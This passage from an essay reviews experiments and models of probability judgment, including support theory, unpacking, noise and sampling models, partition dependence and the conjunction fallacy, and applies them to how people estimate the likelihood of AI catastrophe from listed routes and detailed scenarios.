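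The physicians in Tel Aviv give another reason to doubt the objection, because they knew that colleagues were judging other prognoses for the same patient and so had little cause to think that theirs was special. But the best answer to the objection is an experiment in which participants could see that chance had picked the question. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler asked 196 Stanford students to write down the last digit of their telephone number and then estimate the percentage of American married couples with exactly that many children. The three most accurate students would each win $10. The students had no reason to think that a telephone number carried information about family size, yet their average estimates for zero to nine children added up to 199%.

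This rules out the hint as a complete explanation when separate people judge separate parts and the total comes out too high. It is weaker evidence against the hint when people read a list and give one number for the whole. The medical students deciding on a CAT scan had no reason to think the list was random. A student who read that a case "obviously" allowed for an infection inside the skull could reasonably conclude that someone competent had considered one. Written accounts of AI catastrophe resemble the CAT scan experiment more than the telephone number one, because readers know that their authors chose which routes to include.

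### Five ways out of a search area

Few experiments ask people for a probability, have them consider the ways the event could happen, and then ask again. Kenneth Hill did this with professionals and trained volunteers who plan searches for people missing in the wilderness. These planners draw a boundary around a primary search area, then assign a probability to each segment inside it and to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside. According to Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, the most common reason a search takes too long is that the missing person has left the area and the planners were slow to extend it.

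He interviewed 32 men at a search and rescue conference, who had planned about 26 searches each on average. They looked at a map of a forest in Nova Scotia where a 27-year-old deer hunter had gone missing. The search area covered 29 square kilometres and was bounded mostly by water. Each planner first estimated the probabilities that the hunter was inside and outside the area. Then half of them judged five segments of the area one by one, while the other half judged five ways the hunter might have left it, such as a trail running east or a stretch of boundary that searchers had marked only with tape. Finally, everyone estimated the two overall probabilities again.

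| What the planner considered in between | Inside, before | Inside, after | Outside, before | Outside, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five segments of the search area | 81% | 85% | 16% | 14% |
| Five ways out of the search area | 78% | 78% | 19% | 22% |

The two groups' estimates changed in different directions, as support theory predicts. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the hypothesis they had just broken down. Among those who considered how the hunter could have left the area, the average estimate for "outside" rose by three points, while the average for "inside" stayed at 78%. The two estimates had originally added up to 97%, so the increase brought the total to 100%.

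A small rise can still matter in a search. Each time searchers cover ground without finding anyone, planners revise their numbers by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the teams cover the whole area once and would have had a 70% chance of finding the hunter if he was there. If P is the starting probability that he is outside, the revised probability is

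P / (1 − 0.7 × (1 − P))

A starting figure of 19% rises to 44%, and one of 22% rises to 48%. A planner who started at 5% would have reached only 15%, and might send the teams over the same ground again.

The planners who had just put the probability of being outside at 19% gave an average total of 72% to the five separate parts, which together cover every way of being outside. These totals varied widely. Across both groups, 25 of the 32 planners gave the parts a higher total than the whole. Yet when Hill asked for the overall figure again, the planners whose totals had averaged 72% gave 22%. They did not add up their answers, and most of the support for the parts disappeared once they thought about "outside" as one thing, as we would expect from repacking.

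The second estimate may have moved so little because the planners already knew about the weak places in the boundary. Before anyone gave a first estimate, the interviewer had pointed these out on the map and said that the hunter could have left through them, so the five routes were not new to them. Eight of the sixteen more experienced planners raised their estimates, compared with three of the sixteen less experienced ones. With groups this small, the difference may well be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that expertise protects people from the effect.

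### Lists that lower the judged probability

All the results described so far are compatible with the rule that unpacking can add support but not remove it. But in the late 1990s, several psychologists began to find that listing examples of an event could make it seem less likely. Students judged "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".

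Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, suspected that people who hear a category name judge only its typical cases. Asked about natural causes of death, they think of heart disease and cancer. Mentioning a typical case would then change nothing, because people already have it in mind, but mentioning an atypical one would add a poor example of the category to the judgment.

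They tested this on 162 first-year students in Durham, England, and Greensboro, North Carolina. One question described Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Some students read the question in that form. Others read a version that named either tarantulas, which people can easily imagine a child hating, or horses, which they can imagine less easily. Two more groups answered the original question after a minute memorising a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses".

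| What the student read, in Sarah's case | Average judgment over all items |
|---|---|
| "some types of pets" | 56.2 |
| "tarantulas or some other types of pets" | 57.3 |
| "horses or some other types of pets" | 44.6 |
| "some types of pets", after memorising "tarantulas" | 55.1 |
| "some types of pets", after memorising "horses" | 55.0 |

Naming an atypical example lowered the judged probability by nearly 12 points, while naming a typical one made no reliable difference. The result comes from only seven items, because Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski dropped an eighth for which the students' typicality ratings were the reverse of what was intended. The decrease was statistically reliable across students and, less strongly, across items.

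Students in the memorising groups had "horses" fresh in their minds, but they gave the same answers as everyone else as long as the question didn't mention horses. This suggests that a poor example lowers the judged probability only when it is part of what the student is judging.

However, the students may have thought that the question had changed. Someone who reads "horses or some other types of pets" may suppose that the question means large animals, or pets that children normally like, and give a lower number because that event is narrower. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tried to prevent this by stating the alternative each time, "as opposed to loving all pets", which makes clear that any disliked pet counts. They agree that their effect depends on how people interpret categories, but they think people judge categories this way in general, and that the effect is not a misunderstanding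 peculiar to the experiment.

They also point out that there was little evidence for the opposite effect. Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted in three cases that a list would raise the judged probability of the whole, and observed this in two. In one, people thought a trial was more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to "not result in a guilty verdict". In the other, they thought homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger was more likely than homicide. Both lists plausibly supplied something the short version had left out, since many people asked about the absence of a guilty verdict don't think of a hung jury, and a mention of acquaintances can bring crimes of passion to mind.

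Three years later, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that typical examples made no difference and atypical ones lowered the judgment. They concluded that support theory, as it stood, couldn't account for the findings. Yuval Rottenstreich had helped revise the theory in 1997, so the criticism did not come only from its opponents.

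The pet question confounds typicality with support, because horses are both an atypical example of a pet that a child hates and a weak reason for thinking that Sarah hates one. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai explain in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* how the 2004 work separated the two. An atypical example displaces the typical ones a person would otherwise have considered. The judged probability rises if the atypical example offers more support than those it displaces, and falls if it offers less, as when a list of diseases opens with pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis. Sloman and colleagues found both effects. Later researchers found similar effects when people estimated how long a task would take them and how much they would spend.

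### Three repairs that fit the same numbers

Support theory can accommodate these results only by giving up the rule that unpacking never reduces support. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest three ways to do this. A listed item could have negative support and count against the hypothesis. People could average the support of the items rather than add it up, as the theory says they do. Or a listed item could displace a better one that would otherwise have come to mind.

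Invented numbers for Sarah and the pets make the proposals easier to compare. Let "loves all pets" have a support of 5 throughout.

| Repair | Support for "some types of pets" | Support for "horses or some other types of pets" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative support | tarantulas 3 + snakes 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 − 2 for horses = 4 |
| Averaging | average of tarantulas 6 and snakes 6 = 6 | average of horses 2 and other types 6 = 4 |
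| Displacement | tarantulas 3 + snakes 3 = 6 | tarantulas 3 + horses 1 = 4 |

All three repairs give a judged probability of 6/11, or 55%, for the short description and 4/9, or 44%, for the one with horses. Both are close to the students' answers, so we can't tell from the basic result which repair is right, though other considerations help a little.

Negative support is the least attractive option. If horses have a support of −2 and someone asks how likely it is that Sarah hates horses, the formula gives −2/(−2 + 5), a probability of minus 67%. Negative support could therefore only apply to items inside a longer list, and we would then have to explain why the same item has a different support when it stands alone.

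Independent evidence supports averaging. Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood (1999), whose experiments Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski describe, told people about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman. "Linda is a journalist" got more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". Adding could not produce this result, because even a slight resemblance to a realtor would contribute some support, but the average of a good match and a poor one is lower than the good match alone. Averaging works badly in other cases, though. If people averaged the support for homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger, the pair could never get more support than the stronger of the two, and a long list of causes could never get more than its strongest member.

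Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski therefore suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance, as with Linda or Sarah, and add when they judge by how often something happens or by reasons. In support of this, the reversal with the journalist and the realtor disappeared when the question was about a randomly selected American, which gave people no particular person to judge by resemblance. The proposal makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher now has to know what kind of evidence people will use before predicting how a list will change the judged probability.

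Displacement explains why atypical examples can raise a judgment as well as lower it, though averaging can explain that too. For displacement to occur, the wording has to direct people to the example, presumably because they take a named item to be part of what they must judge. If one memory crowding out another were enough, the students who had memorised "horses" should also have failed to think of tarantulas and given lower answers.

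### Similar and varied examples

None of the repairs accounts for a later finding about the list as a whole rather than its separate members. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai asked Italians how likely it was that a randomly chosen Italian businessman would travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Others were asked about "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". The researchers had used pilot studies to match the cities one for one, so that the two lists were equally typical and equally well supported, but the first named only cities in Eastern Europe.

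Participants judged twelve events of this kind on an eleven-step scale from 0% to 100%. In a pilot experiment, the average judgment was about 55% for descriptions with varied examples and about 49% for those with similar ones. With 131 new participants, the averages were about 54% and 49%. The pilot also included the packed descriptions, which list no examples, and their average fell between the other two. Listing examples can therefore apparently raise or lower the judged probability, depending on which examples the writer picks.

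Adding, averaging and displacement all depend on the support of the individual items, which was equal here, so all three imply equal answers. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai examined two factors that these accounts might leave out.

Similar examples may have led people to take the question more narrowly, so that "some other European city" came to mean some other city in the East. To test this, the researchers asked 102 people whether various trips, gifts and so on would fulfil a prediction worded with either similar or varied examples. People who had read varied examples classified every case correctly for 10.6 of the twelve predictions on average, against 9.6 for those who had read similar ones. Some narrowing did happen, then, and it was significant for three of the predictions, all with vague categories such as a present for one's mother. But in the earlier experiments, the advantage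 of varied examples was no larger for those three than for the other nine.

Another possible explanation was that varied examples might help people recall more kinds of city, disease or car, and so form a fuller picture of the category. In an experiment with 494 people, those who read varied examples again gave higher probabilities, about 66% against 60%. When participants then listed other members of the category, those who had read varied examples didn't find this easier or list more members, but their lists covered slightly more kinds, 2.99 on average compared with 2.76. This difference did not account for the difference in probability. The effect has been found repeatedly, but nobody has yet explained it.

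That result is a problem for support theory in a way the pet result is not. Unpacking is usually said to raise a probability because the list reminds people of things they would have missed. Here researchers measured what came to mind, and it didn't predict the judgments.

The original prediction holds only under certain conditions. A list tends to raise the judged probability when it names possibilities that the person wouldn't have counted and now finds well supported. It changes little if the person already had those possibilities in mind, and it can lower the estimate if they are unfamiliar and seem poorly supported. On this view, the same list of routes to AI catastrophe could have opposite effects on different readers. Someone who has never considered an engineered pandemic, and finds the idea credible, may raise their estimate. A researcher who has discussed pandemics for years may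 not change theirs. A third reader, who had been thinking vaguely of war and sabotage, may become less worried after reading a list that opens with swarms of microscopic robots.

These are extrapolations from experiments about children's pets and businessmen's travels, where people already knew plenty of typical examples. It isn't obvious what a typical AI catastrophe would be. For people who take their examples from films, the routes to catastrophe that specialists consider most serious may be atypical.

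### Clumsy descriptions and small numbers

A list can also lower an event's judged probability without containing any weak items. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) ran six studies in which greater detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already call the details to mind easily. For a die roll, "a two, a four or a six" adds no information to "an even number", but it takes more effort to understand. Redden and Frederick found evidence that people treat this effort as a sign that the event is improbable.

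This effect works against any increase from being reminded, and a given list may produce both. A long list of unfamiliar causes can raise the judged probability more by what it adds than it lowers it by being hard to read, while a list of familiar causes has only the lowering effect. The two effects may have been about equal for the planners who looked for the missing hunter, since they had already heard about the weak places in the boundary, though Hill's experiment wasn't designed to detect whether a list's difficulty lowered their estimates.

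The lists in all these experiments gave no probabilities, so people had to judge for themselves how likely each item was. Health and safety advice often includes the numbers. For example, a leaflet might give a house a 20% chance of flooding in the next thirty years, made up of 12% from the river and 8% from blocked drains. Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2022), studied descriptions of this sort in seven main experiments and six supplementary ones. People who were told the correct total probability of an outcome judged it less likely when they were also told the probabilities of the separate pathways to it. This happened with both good and bad outcomes.

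Each pathway's probability is no higher than the total, so a reader given a breakdown sees smaller numbers. Karmarkar and Kupor found that adding a low-probability pathway could make an outcome feel less likely even when it raised the outcome's actual probability. In the flooding example, adding a 2% chance of a burst water main would raise the total to 22% but could leave the householder less concerned. Support theory cannot account for this result if the new pathway contributes any support. A reader who averaged the probabilities would respond this way, because 12% and 8% average 10%, and adding the 2% lowers the average to about 7%.

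So it matters whether an account of AI catastrophe only names the routes or also gives each a probability. A writer who assigns 3% to a pandemic, 2% to a loss of control and 1% to war may mean to explain why the total is as high as 6%, but may leave readers with the impression of several unlikely events. Karmarkar and Kupor's participants knew the true total, and their judgments still fell below it. Readers of an AI forecast don't know the true total, so the small numbers might influence them more, or they might dismiss all the figures as guesses.

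## Other explanations of why the parts add up to more than the whole

In support theory, the parts add up to more than the whole because of what each description brings to mind. But random errors in consulting memory can produce the same excess, even in someone whose beliefs are coherent and who is unaffected by the wording.

### Counting from a faulty memory

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people judge probabilities by counting. A person's memory holds many episodes, each with a mark for whether a given event happened in it. To judge how likely rain is, the person counts the rainy days they remember and divides by the total number of days they remember. They do this correctly, except that they have a small chance, d, of misreading each day's mark, whether the day was rainy or dry.

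It might seem that these mistakes would cancel out. They don't, because when rain is rare there are many more dry days to misread. If 10 days out of 100 were rainy and d is 0.1, the person will on average miss one rainy day and count nine dry days as rainy, ending up with 18. When an event has a true proportion P in memory, the average estimate is

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

The first term on the left covers the occurrences that the person reads correctly, and the second covers the non-occurrences that they misread. Estimates are too high for events below 50% and too low for events above 50%.

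Suppose someone now splits the event into n parts that don't overlap and whose probabilities add up to P. The person makes a fresh set of mistakes for every part, so each estimate contains its own d, and together they come to

(1 − 2d)P + nd

The estimate for the whole contains d only once, so the sum of the estimates for the n parts exceeds it by (n − 1)d, which grows with the number of parts.

With d = 0.05, a person will judge an event with a probability of 0.30 at 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.05, or 0.32. If the event has three equal parts of 0.10, they will judge each part at 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.14, for a total of 0.42. The total is 0.10 higher because d is added three times instead of once. This happens even if the person already had all three parts in mind when judging the whole event.

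For an event and its opposite, the two estimates add up to (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1. So a single assumption about misreading gives totals above 100% for long lists and 100% for pairs, the combination that Tversky and Koehler built into their theory.

The best evidence for the model comes from predictions that have no obvious basis in support theory. Costello and Watts asked 83 people how likely a random day in Ireland was to be cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold", "cloudy or cold", and so on for twelve pairs of weather types. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). In the model, each side of that equation includes d twice, so the errors should cancel, and on average the two sides differed by only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. Yet in 49% of cases the same people had rated "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts.

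In a second experiment, with 66 people, Costello and Watts also used sums in which the mistakes should not cancel. For example, the estimates for "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy and not cold" should add up to d more than the estimate for "cloudy". Four sums of this type were between 22.5 and 26.5 points too high. Two others, for which the model predicts an excess of 2d, were 48.7 and 52.7 points too high, about twice as much.

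These results put d at about 0.25, far above the 0.05 in the worked example, and other studies imply other values. For natural death, where the three parts added up to 15 points more than the whole, d would have to be 0.075. When the parts cover every possibility, their total should be 1 + (n − 2)d, so d would have to be about 0.12 for the ten family sizes, which added up to 199%, and 0.32 for the four heart attack prognoses, which added up to 164%. Perhaps d varies because some topics are harder to remember accurately than others, but then researchers would have to measure it for each new topic before the model could predict much.

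The college majors are a worse problem for this model. When the imaginary student had taken statistics, the judged probabilities of the four majors totalled 218%, an average of about 55% each. Four exclusive possibilities should average 25%, and random misreading can raise that average towards 50% but never past it. The result doesn't refute the model, because Costello and Watts restrict it to simple probabilities and these judgments were conditional on the student's course. But it does show that something besides random misreading can make the parts too large.

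### Very small probabilities

The noise matters most for rare events, because the added d can be many times larger than the probability itself.

| Underlying credence | Average answer if d = 0.05 | Average answer if d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 25.5% |
| 10% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If d is 0.05, someone with a credence of 0.001 will report about 5% on average, and so will someone whose credence is a hundred times smaller. Two groups in a survey could therefore appear to agree about a remote danger even though one considers it a hundred times likelier than the other does. If the danger were split into ten routes, each with a credence of 0.0001, the reports would add up to about 50%.

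An average answer of 5% for an AI catastrophe could therefore come from people who consider it nearly impossible. But the model can't hold for every question. In the table, the median attorney in the survey about President Clinton gave 0% to the legislature granting immunity, and such answers would be rare if people always misread a twentieth of their memories. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, using the example of a flying cat made of cheese outside the house, an idea people presumably reject without counting anything.

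It isn't clear whether people judge AI catastrophe by counting cases or by following an argument. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so anyone who counts must be counting cases they have imagined or seen in films. Someone who instead thinks the idea makes no sense may sincerely answer 0%.

### Samples from memory and imagination

In other models people also count cases, but the excess arises differently. In MINERVA-DM, a memory model that Dougherty and colleagues published in 1999, a person counts every memory that is similar enough to the event in question. Someone judging deaths from stroke may also count some deaths from heart attacks, and then count those again when asked about heart attacks. Because some cases are counted under more than one part, the total rises with the number of parts. Costello and Watts object that these errors can only add cases, so the model can't explain why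 the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, start from the small number of cases that anyone can recall or imagine before answering. Someone at a village fair wonders whether they could knock a coconut off its stand with one throw. They imagine a single throw, and it succeeds. The proportion of successes is 100%, but it would be silly to conclude that they can't miss. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people correct for this by acting as if they had also seen a few extra cases, half of them successes and half failures. If S of the N imagined cases are successes, the answer is

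(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the number of extra cases on each side. With β = 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3.

The average answer has the same form as in the noise model, with β/(N + 2β) in place of d. A person with β = 1 who imagines 18 cases gives the same average answers as someone with d = 0.05. If none of the 18 cases ends in disaster, they will answer 1/20, or 5%.

The main difference between the models is that the noise model explains the shift towards 50% as an error caused by misread memories, while the Bayesian sampler explains it as a sensible correction for having too few cases. The correction makes individual estimates more accurate on average but inconsistent with one another. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that it is ideal, because people apply it to every question, even when they know enough about the subject to do better. A bias towards 50% makes sense for a coconut,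 where either result is plausible, but much less sense for human extinction.

The models also make different predictions about what happens when a person thinks for longer. With a fixed d, reading more memories makes the answers steadier but doesn't bring their average closer to P. In the Bayesian sampler, the extra cases count for less as the real ones accumulate, so a person with β = 1 who imagines 198 catastrophe-free futures will answer 0.5%, not 5%. If this is how people judge AI catastrophe, the upward bias should be smaller for someone who has thought through many possible futures than for someone who answers a survey in ten seconds. This assumes that the person imagines a representative selection of futures, which someone paid to study disasters may not do.

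As described so far, neither model accounts for the effect of how a single question is worded. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a more realistic kind of search, in which each idea leads to a similar one, so the starting point matters. A person asked about diseases who starts from a common one soon thinks of other common ones. If the question mentions a rare disease first, they may use their few samples on similar diseases, where there is little to find, and give a lower answer. This would explain why naming horses made people think a child was less likely to hate some types of pet. It fits less well with the lists of varied and similar cities, where the kinds of example people could recall afterwards didn't account for the difference in their answers.

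### Equal shares for the options on offer

The number of options in a question may also affect the answer, whatever the options are. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich proposed in 2003 that people begin by giving every option an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In one of their examples, described in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018), people gave a higher probability to "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" than to "the hottest day next week will be Sunday". The first wording suggests two options, Sunday or not Sunday, with a probability of one half each, while the second suggests seven days with a probability of one seventh each.

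Researchers call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. A simple version is a weighted average:

judged probability = (1 − w) × credence + w / n

where n is the number of options and w is the weight of the equal share. A person who thinks all seven days equally likely has a credence of 14% for Sunday. If w is 0.3, they will answer 14% when they think of seven days, but 25% when they think of two possibilities. Nobody needs reminding that Monday is a day of the week, so forgetting can't be the cause.

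The hospital doctors who read about the actress with abdominal pain show how large the effect might be. The short list had three options and the long list had six, so an even split would have lowered gastroenteritis from 33% to 17%. The doctors' averages were 31% and 16%. On the long list, an even split would have given 67% to the four options that replaced "none of the above", and the doctors gave them 69%. But the doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, rather than the 33% of an even split, so they were using some of what they knew.

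Support theory also predicts that the doctors' answers would change, so the case fits both explanations. Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that reminders, unclear categories and hints from the experimenter can't fully explain results of this kind. In their studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were prone to it.

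The predictions for the 1998 Oscars count against the simplest version, in which w is constant. Judging one film first turns five options into two, which raises the equal share from 20% to 50%, so every film's probability should rise by the same number of points. *Titanic* rose by 21 points, but *The Full Monty* stayed between 3.5% and 10% throughout. The students may have kept all five films in mind whatever the format, which would explain the result for *The Full Monty* but not the rise for *Titanic*.

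Money and competition don't remove the effect. In *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, Sonnemann and colleagues (2013) studied prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. They ran a laboratory market and a several-week field experiment on basketball and World Cup football. In both, dividing a range of outcomes into more contracts raised the probability that prices implied for that range. Existing markets for economic statistics and horse races showed a similar pattern. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that only partition dependence fits all four sets of data, though some special explanation might account for any one of them.

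The future of AI doesn't come in natural units, as days of the week, football teams and horses do, so a question can divide it into "catastrophe or no catastrophe" or into ten outcomes of which catastrophe is one. Since the bias is larger when people know less, the choice of division could matter a good deal for members of the public, who would start from 50% with two outcomes and 10% with ten.

### Quantum probability

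Some psychologists replace the usual rules of probability with those of quantum theory, without claiming that anything quantum happens in the brain. Busemeyer and colleagues represent a person's state of mind as an arrow in a space and each possible answer as a direction or plane in it. The closer the arrow lies to an answer, the more probable the person judges it. Considering one question can turn the arrow, which changes the answer to the next. A person judging "murder" goes straight to that answer, while "murder by a stranger or by an acquaintance" takes them there by two indirect routes. The probability of the direct route equals the sum of the indirect ones plus an extra quantity, called interference, which can be positive or negative. Negative interference makes the unpacked description more probable than the packed one. With an atypical example, the interference is positive. Thinking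 first of pneumonia makes "death from disease" harder to reach than going there directly, so the judged probability falls. Because interference can take either sign, it can fit a rise or a fall after the fact, but it predicts one only if a researcher has measured the relevant angles beforehand. Aerts, Beltran and colleagues (2016), who favour a broader quantum-like theory, add in *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* that the explanation assumes everyone considers the smaller question first, which the experiments don't require them to do.

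### Recent comparisons

Huang and colleagues tested a newer quantum model, the quantum sequential sampler, against the Bayesian sampler on one of the largest sets of probability judgments. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, 1,162 Americans each gave 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states, alone and in combination. In the new model, a person has an internal quantum probability and gathers samples until they are ready to give a number. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that the quantum model consistently outperformed the Bayesian sampler when the researchers tested how well each model generalised. Emmanuel Pothos worked on both papers, so this assessment is not independent. In a further comparison that also included the noise model, Huang and Busemeyer again found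 that the quantum sampler did best, though they report limitations.

Huang and colleagues added up the probabilities that people gave to opposite outcomes, for single states and for combinations of states, and the total exceeded 100% in 72.1% of cases. The excess appeared even for the simplest pair, Biden winning a state and Trump winning it. The noise model, the Bayesian sampler and the original support theory all imply an average of exactly 100% for that pair, so this finding counts against all three. Some participants may not have moved the answer slider far enough from its starting point of 50, but that would leave the total for two opposites near 100%. The questions don't make the error unavoidable either, because GPT-5's totals were very close to 100% when Imannezhad and colleagues gave it the same task.

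These results make MINERVA-DM look more plausible. Costello and Watts criticised it because its errors only add cases, but here people's errors did raise the estimates for both sides. The asymmetric version of support theory, in which a hypothesis gets more support when it is the one being judged, could also produce totals above 100%. But the totals for the attorneys and for the question about gasoline and alcohol fell below 100%, so a fixed upward error cannot explain all the results.

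None of these comparisons included support theory, and the 78 questions did not include packed and unpacked descriptions of the same event. The quantum sampler's success is therefore weak evidence about how rewording a question about a single event changes the answer.

### One question, two wordings

Most estimates of AI catastrophe come from a person answering just one question. The explanations differ on whether rewording that question should change the answer, and on whether the person has a settled belief to report.

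| Account | Does rewording a single question change the answer? | Is there a stable belief behind the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Support theory | Yes, if the new wording adds support | The theory doesn't say |
| Noise model | No, in its basic form | Yes, the proportion P |
| Bayesian sampler | No, in its basic form | Yes, but the person sees only a small sample of it |
| Sampling with a starting point | Yes, up or down | Yes, though a short search may miss much of it |
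| Equal shares | Yes, if the number of options changes | Yes, mixed with the equal share |
| Quantum probability | Yes, up or down | A state of mind, but no one number that every wording measures |

Zhu and colleagues say that the noise model explains why estimates for the parts add up to more than the whole when people judge the parts separately, but not why unpacking a single description changes its estimate. A later version of the model comes closer to explaining this, because in it people misread the marks for events joined by "and" or "or" more often than those for simple events. An unpacked description contains "or", so its estimate should be nearer to 50% than the packed description's. If the misreading rate d is 0.05 for "closes early" and 0.08 for "closes early because of reviews, illness or the building", the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.30 would rise from 0.32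 to about 0.33.

The question about children and pets is evidence against this as a general explanation, because the students' answers depended on which examples were listed. Naming an atypical example lowered their average from above 50 to below it. Extra noise could bring an average closer to 50, but it couldn't move it past 50. It also couldn't explain why naming tarantulas left the answer almost unchanged, since that description has an "or" in it too.

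The noise model still has a practical advantage, because anyone who knows d can calculate the underlying belief from the average answer. If a group's answers average 10% and d is 0.05, the underlying belief is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 5.6%. If d is 0.10, it is zero. But the correction is only as good as the estimate of d, and a value measured with questions about Irish weather is a poor guide to questions about AI.

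This also assumes that P stays fixed. For the weather, P clearly comes from the days a person has lived through. For AI catastrophe, people have to imagine the cases. A detailed scenario might change P by permanently changing what they can imagine, or it might only supply the first few cases that come to mind that afternoon. Either would raise their estimate. If the scenario only supplied the first few cases, the increase should shrink when people think about the question for longer, because the starting point matters less as each idea leads to the next. It should also be gone if they answer afresh some weeks later. If the scenario changed P, the increase should remain in both situations.

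## How a detailed story makes an event seem more likely

People often find a story more believable as it gains details, even though each uncertain detail makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a story about the future has five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step is more likely than not, but the probability of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A sixth step of the same kind lowers it to about 12%.

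The experiments with lists can't settle why a detailed story makes an event seem more likely, because a scenario covers only the cases in which all its steps occur, so it is not an unpacking of the event. Reading a scenario can raise two probability estimates. The first is for the whole story. The reader may judge it more likely than they would have judged its ending alone, which breaks the conjunction rule. The second is for the ending, however it comes about, and the reader may have good reason to raise that estimate.

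### Stories judged more likely than their endings

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 students in British Columbia. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. This error, judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, is called the conjunction fallacy. If people only made random errors in reading their memories, the basic version of that explanation would predict the fallacy in at most about half of them, so something else must be involved.

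Many people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because she sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller. When the question called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule that a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts. Stories about the future depend more on causes than on this kind of resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of causes by telling 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men. They found that 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., and only 29% of a new group made the error. A heart attack and an age over 55 were each as likely as before, but one man's age did not help explain the other man's heart attack.

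Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another study, students read about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked four possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When it added that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The longer statement describes a less probable event, because it excludes killings from revenge or in self-defence.

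Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive or cause tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted. The last condition implies that a story should raise the judged probability less for readers who already know its main cause.

They then tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year, and in July they asked 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the congress group were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a cause, and rated how likely it was by choosing one of nine probabilities, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

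| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Average for the outcome alone | Average for the cause and outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| A 30% drop in US oil consumption | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

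The professionals who judged the invasion and the break in relations together gave them more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave the break alone. That ratio understates the inconsistency, because a break could also happen without an invasion. If half of all possible breaks would involve an invasion of Poland, someone who gives 0.47% to the invasion and break together should give 0.94% to a break from any cause, nearly seven times what the other group gave it. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the effect was smaller for oil because a drop in consumption already makes people think of a rise in prices.

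The averages are geometric means, which suit a scale whose steps are multiples of one another. No one who read about Poland also estimated the chance of a break from any cause, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual forecaster gave contradictory estimates. It shows that a story can receive a higher estimate than its ending does on its own, but not directly that reading the story raised anyone's estimate of the ending. A coherent person who puts the story at 0.47% must put the ending at least that high, but Tversky and Kahneman warn against assuming that people's judgments are coherent in this way.

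### Whether people answered another question

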